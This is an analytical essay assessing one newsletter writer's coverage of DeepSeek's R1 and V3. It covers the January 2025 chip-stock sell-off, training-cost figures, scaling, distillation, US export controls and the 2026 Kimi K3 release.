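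That day's share prices count against him. A tariff on Taiwanese chips should have hurt Apple, since TSMC makes its processors, but Apple's shares rose and helped lift the Dow. AMD, which also depends on TSMC, fell only 6.4%. Electricity companies that hoped to supply AI data centres fell sharply, according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025). Fear that AI will need less computing explains that fall much better than a chip tariff does.

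The week's delay is less puzzling than Lee makes it seem. Specialists had read the paper by the Tuesday, but the app reached the top of the charts only at the weekend, and by then many investors who would never open a technical report had heard of DeepSeek. The delay is still odd, because a market should respond quickly to public information. It suggests that investors were reacting to the publicity, which gives some support to Lee's other argument, that the fall was a mistake whatever caused it. Like Rasgon, Lee expected people to use many more tokens if they became cheaper, and reasoning models use a great many.

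Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that investors had erred but was certain that DeepSeek had prompted them to sell. Nolan (2025), in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*, reported his view that they thought computing power mattered only for a model's initial training and overlooked how much the later training for reasoning would need. Huang has a commercial interest in this view because Nvidia sells the chips. Chen, whose company, OpenAI, buys them, made a similar point when he congratulated DeepSeek, saying that OpenAI meant to put more computing power into both kinds of training.

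### What happened to OpenAI's prices

OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at the end of the same week. On 3 February, Krietzberg reported in *What DeepSeek means for the future of America's AI edge* that o3-mini cost $4.40 per million output tokens, a price he called "quite competitive" with R1. That was twice R1's price, while o1 had cost 27 times as much as R1.

OpenAI's o3-mini is weak evidence for his forecast, though it appeared to fulfil it in under two weeks. OpenAI had unveiled the model in December, before R1 was public, and releasing a cheap new model is different from cutting the price of an old one. The decision to offer o3-mini to free ChatGPT users was a clearer sign of pressure. OpenAI announced this after R1's release, and Latent Space's *Why o3-mini had to be free* (2025) linked it to a coming price war among reasoning models. There was no sign yet of customers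 leaving. Krietzberg's edition cited a report that ChatGPT's paying subscribers had tripled to more than 15 million, though most of that growth must have come before R1.

A year later, Siegler's *DeepSought* judged the DeepSeek moment "more of a hiccup" than a "turning point", though also a wake-up call. That is a fair description of what happened in the stock market, but a little unfair to DeepSeek. When the company released previews of its V4 model in 2026, Willison described them as almost at the frontier for a fraction of the price, roughly what people had said about R1.

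### Nvidia after the sell-off

Nolan reported that Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses by 21 February 2025. Five days later the company announced quarterly revenue of $39.3 billion, up 78% from a year before. *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings* (McKenna, 2025) put full-year revenue at a record $130.5 billion. Nvidia's finance chief argued that a reasoning model could need 100 times as much computing per task as one that answers at once.

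In *Nvidia beats expectations, but Wall Street wanted more*, published on the morning of 27 February, Krietzberg correctly predicted that Nvidia would "bleed" that day. The shares fell by more than 8% and closed at about $120, barely above the $118 they had reached on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off. Nvidia is the last of the big technology companies to report, so the earnings season ended with his condition much closer to being met than the talk of a recovery suggests. "The rest" were mixed. By his count, Google had lost more than 10% in a month and Microsoft 7%, while Apple and Meta had gained about 6%. He didn't mention the condition, but he ended the edition with a readers' poll headed "Bubble, burst?"

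Krietzberg would have been badly wrong if he had declared that the bubble was bursting. A year later Nvidia was the most valuable public company in the world, as Goldman (2026) noted in Fortune. No one could have used a few weeks of share prices to tell the start of a collapse from an ordinary bad month, particularly when, as Krietzberg wrote, investors were also worried about tariffs and falling consumer confidence.

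Nvidia's later revenue is relevant to the fear behind the sell-off, though not to that condition, which concerned share prices in early 2025. On 17 November 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That was double the figure of a year earlier and nearly three times the one that had failed to impress Wall Street in February 2025. Cheap Chinese models had not stopped customers from buying chips, so Rasgon's reading has held up far better than Alshikh's. But the revenue figure doesn't show whether there is a bubble. That depends on whether customers such as the large cloud companies, which supplied about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in early 2025, will earn back what they spend.

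The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The fall came far too late to count towards the condition of 28 January, and it had different causes. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the worst day to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the effect of the midterm elections on data-centre construction.

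The 2026 fall lends some support to Krietzberg's earlier prediction that the bubble would burst that year. He named the right year and one of the right reasons, the doubtful returns on all that spending. It is less clear whether the fall amounts to a burst. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq stood at 24,187 after another drop on 4 December 2026. That was still about 25% above its close on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off.

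## Computing power, export controls and the race with China

Much of the alarm over DeepSeek came from the reported $5.6 million cost of training V3, the language model from which DeepSeek made R1. In his edition of 28 January 2025, Krietzberg called V3 "the real punchline" of the story.

### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek sets out the calculation in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its staff trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with US rules on sales to China. The main stage took 2,664,000 chip-hours. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and a last stage that taught it to follow instructions took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

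2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

This cost figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek states, earlier research and trial runs. The rental price is hypothetical, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

The chip-hours are plausible, though some commentators doubted the figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 million chip-hours.

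On 21 January, Krietzberg stated as fact that training DeepSeek's V3 had cost "only $5.6 million", compared with hundreds of millions for prominent American models. He did not mention what the figure left out, and the comparison exaggerated the gap. The V3 figure was based on chip rental prices. Calculated the same way, the cost of training the largest Llama 3.1 model was roughly $60 million to $90 million, and Anthropic spent tens of millions training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A week later, Krietzberg wrote more carefully that DeepSeek had "reportedly" trained V3 for that sum, and that training was only one of many costs.

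On 3 February, Krietzberg cited an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that DeepSeek was probably operating a $500 million cluster of fairly advanced Nvidia chips. He did not explain how this fitted with the $5.6 million figure, so a reader could easily have concluded that DeepSeek had lied.

The two figures measure different things. In the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated what DeepSeek had spent on chips over its whole history. They believed it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it. The chips were in several places, so "cluster" is misleading, and the two companies also used them for trading, research and answering customers' requests. V3's final training run used about 4% of them for less than two months. Patel and colleagues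 compared the $5.6 million to the price of one part on a product's bill of materials. Their total is an outside estimate, but even if it is far too high, the V3 figure is a poor guide to the cost of building a company like DeepSeek.

Krietzberg was right on 21 January that R1's own training cost was unclear, but DeepSeek disclosed it in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero, the experimental model, took 101,000 H800 GPU hours, R1 took 41,000, and producing training examples took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. Patel and colleagues had suspected DeepSeek of omitting the figure to hide how many chips it had. The published hours were only about 5% of V3's, though, like V3's, they exclude preparatory experiments.

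### Whether DeepSeek disproved scaling

Krietzberg concluded on 28 January that DeepSeek "appears to be evidence" that scaling is neither a law nor "the only (or best)" way to develop more advanced models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of earlier training runs, for estimating how much better a model will predict text as its size, training text and computing power increase. He was right that this is not a law of nature, since the pattern could stop at any time, but DeepSeek's V3 model is weak evidence that it had stopped.

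V3 did show that a developer could reach a given level of ability with much less computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours to train, while the largest Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million on better chips and performed comparably or worse. Most of that elevenfold difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, and both models were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

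AI developers were already making savings of this kind. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen by less than half in the five months between the two models, so DeepSeek did considerably better than the trend, at least compared with Meta.

V3's low cost doesn't show whether more computing power still improves a model, or how good V3 would have been with ten times as much. DeepSeek had published its methods, so an American company with far more chips could copy them and train a larger model. Patel and colleagues expected this to happen because AI companies had usually spent their savings on better models.

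*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes from its cost estimate that DeepSeek did not evade the scaling laws. This slightly overstates the result, because the estimate tests how cost relates to a model's size and training text and, as the paper concedes, does not directly bear on performance.

Chinese developers kept scaling up their models, which is better evidence on whether DeepSeek had found a superior route. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has four times as many parameters as V3. In *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it performed in practice about as well as one would expect for its size.

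The claim that scaling is not the only way to improve a model holds up better. R1 improved on V3 because DeepSeek trained it to reason, not because it was bigger. But that training and the long answers it leads to also use computing power, so teaching a model to reason can increase a developer's need for chips as well as reduce it.

### The $50 reasoning model

In *The impact of the DeepSeek effect*, published on 7 February, Krietzberg described an experiment that seemed to make reasoning even cheaper. Researchers had distilled answers from one of Google's Gemini models into a much smaller model, which beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and cost less than $50.

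For their 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded faulty entries and any question that either of two Qwen models could answer. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long chains of reasoning, and trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on them.

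They also controlled how long the model reasoned, which they call budget forcing. If the model runs over its limit, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, forcing the model to answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the program suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait". The model then often rechecks its work and finds a mistake. The technique raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition, from 50% to 56.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers.

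Krietzberg's figures are sound. Sixteen chips for 26 minutes is about 7 chip-hours, which costs $14 to $21 at $2 to $3 an hour. He reported that the model beat o1-preview "by as much as 27%", which is correct as a relative difference (56.7% against 44.6% on the AIME), though the gap was 12 percentage points. He left out that the full o1 scored 74.4% on the same test, and that the model did much worse than o1-preview on graduate-level science questions (59.6% against 73.3%). He also credited the work to Stanford and the University of Michigan, but the researchers were at Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and the company Contextual AI.

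The price covers even less of the real cost than V3's did. It excludes the Gemini answers, the trial runs (one took 394 chip-hours) and Qwen's original training. Before the experiment, Qwen scored 84% on a standard set of competition problems. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect it had learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in that original training, and that their 1,000 examples merely activated the ability.

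Krietzberg explained this dependence well. Distillation, he wrote, relies on "the prior existence of massive models", so the industry's early billions had been necessary. That fits poorly with his suggestion ten days earlier that scaling might not be the best way to make progress. He then called the next round of investment "more questionable", which does not follow if better small models will have to be distilled from better large ones. His doubt makes more sense as a worry about who profits. A company that spends billions on a large model may not earn them back if its rivals can distil it cheaply.

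### The case for and against chip controls

Restricting chip exports to China would achieve little if its developers needed few chips. The White House was considering tighter controls when Krietzberg wrote about the issue on 3 February. Songyee Yoon, founder of the venture capital firm Principal Venture Partners, told him that export bans would give China "a motivation to build their own" chips, as had happened with electric cars. She rejected the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and wanted countries to stop racing and work together on open science.

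Her warning about motivation was reasonable, but her example was poor because nobody had refused to sell China cars. She also did not address what China could do with American chips in the years before it could make equivalents. Krietzberg replied only that the world was unlikely to abandon the race.

He also spoke to Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, who had worked on science policy in the Obama White House. Garg thought outsiders could hardly judge whether the controls were working. The key question, which he said belonged "in a classified setting", was what leading Chinese companies felt was holding them back. He thought the controls were probably failing if the answer was not computing power, but that even a modest American lead might sustain itself if they were slowing China down. He said the US also needed to keep foreign talent and find better uses for its models,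 which he thought could do far more than people were using them for.

Krietzberg accepted this caution, writing that it was "difficult to tell" whether controls were worth pursuing. But he had already published some of the evidence Garg wanted. On 21 January he quoted Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said the year before that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, so his word does not settle the matter, but he was describing his own company's main constraint, which was the one the controls were meant to impose. Krietzberg did not mention the quotation when he discussed the controls with Garg.

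Four days after that discussion, in the 7 February edition, Krietzberg was less cautious. He wrote, in his own voice, that R1 had "proved" the American approach of rushing to improve capabilities "isn't working", because R1 performed on par with OpenAI's model. The same edition features Sean Evins, a former policy director at Meta, who compared the industry to people building a skyscraper, who should not start by decorating the penthouse. Evins argued that the US needed proper governance and public understanding of AI as well as fast innovation.

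Evins had not gone nearly that far, and the evidence does not support that claim. R1 had roughly matched o1, a model from the previous autumn, but OpenAI had already shown the stronger o3, as Krietzberg noted on 21 January. Matching the older model did not show that the American strategy had failed. Besides rushing, the United States was trying to deny China chips, and Liang's complaint suggests that this was having some effect. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, drew a better conclusion when he called a strategy that depends on a lasting American lead "fragile", in a remark Krietzberg also quoted on 21 January.

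DeepSeek was also an imperfect test of the controls. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any restrictions existed. Nvidia then sold the H800 legally in China for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes observers who thought it was too early to judge, because DeepSeek had used chips that Chinese companies could no longer buy legally.

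In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) saw "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but thought it wrong to say that DeepSeek had made large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. Krietzberg's 7 February verdict should have separated these claims. The gaps in the early controls are a reason to doubt how Washington designed them, but DeepSeek's success is not evidence that computing power had stopped mattering.

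### Kimi K3 and the gap in 2026

On his career page, Krietzberg lists the geopolitics of AI among his interests at Puck, but the articles shown on that page are about an AI therapist, an Amazon laboratory and American state laws.

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 was the closest event to a second DeepSeek shock. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington that China was erasing America's lead. Chip shares fell again, and the Nasdaq lost 1.4% the next day, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. That was less than half its loss on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off.

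The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but trailed them in mathematics and was far behind in a British test of cyber skills. The Decoder suggested this unevenness might be a sign of distillation. Mowshowitz thought Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude, but that this explained only part of K3's ability.

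K3 was not especially cheap either. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts its cost at $0.95 per task on a standard set of tests, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By contrast, R1's tokens had cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1's.

The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. V3 matched GPT-4o about seven months after OpenAI released it, and R1 matched o1 about four months after OpenAI first announced it. In 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks five months after Anthropic reported the same ability in one of its models. Three comparisons can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap was closing. Mowshowitz, using a preliminary and unofficial score, placed K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line in an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI,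 so although K3 was a large step for open models, it did not speed up China's progress.

K3 also provided public evidence on Garg's question. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies with more chips run the model instead. The shortage of chips for serving customers suggests that Chinese companies had not learned to do without them, though it does not show how far chips limited K3's training.

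### Chips and Chinese models in US policy

Washington has repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but by August it was allowing them for a 15% fee, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* explained. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, which Washington had barred until then, according to AFP's *Nvidia boss hopeful of China allowing chip sales* (2026).

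Chinese officials then reportedly asked technology companies to halt their H200 orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). Semafor's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China* reported that Beijing later authorised several customers to buy the chip, but that Nvidia had not sold one by mid-May.

These events partly vindicate Yoon. DeepSeek's V4 runs on chips from China's Huawei, according to TechInsights (2026). In eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive blamed the controls for pushing Chinese customers towards Huawei, though he has an interest in selling more chips. But Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests it now wants its own chip industry whether or not America will sell. Even if imposing the controls helped to create the motivation Yoon described, lifting them would probably not remove it.

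Allen's institute, CSIS, accepted in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that controls could at best slow China down. Even that depended on stopping large-scale smuggling and preventing Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia. Neither condition looks secure. In October 2026 American prosecutors accused a Californian, Greg Lui, of smuggling more than $300 million of AI servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*. If the charge is true, his shipments were worth more than half of SemiAnalysis's minimum estimate of DeepSeek's spending on chips, $500 million. Enforcement has also been slow. Officials spent months discussing restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, without adding it to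 the export-control list, according to Zhu (2026), in *America Wants to Stop China's AI*.

The argument has since spread from chips to models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that American companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3. American laboratories want Washington to regulate Chinese distillation of their models, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). In late July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and export blacklisting of Chinese AI companies were possible, and Beijing threatened to retaliate, TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported.

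China might restrict its models before America does. Its regulators have consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of AI models, according to TechCentral's *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (2026). But President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in the week K3 was announced, as Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. If China does limit exports, American companies that build on its models will be in the same position as Llama's users were after Meta closed its next model.
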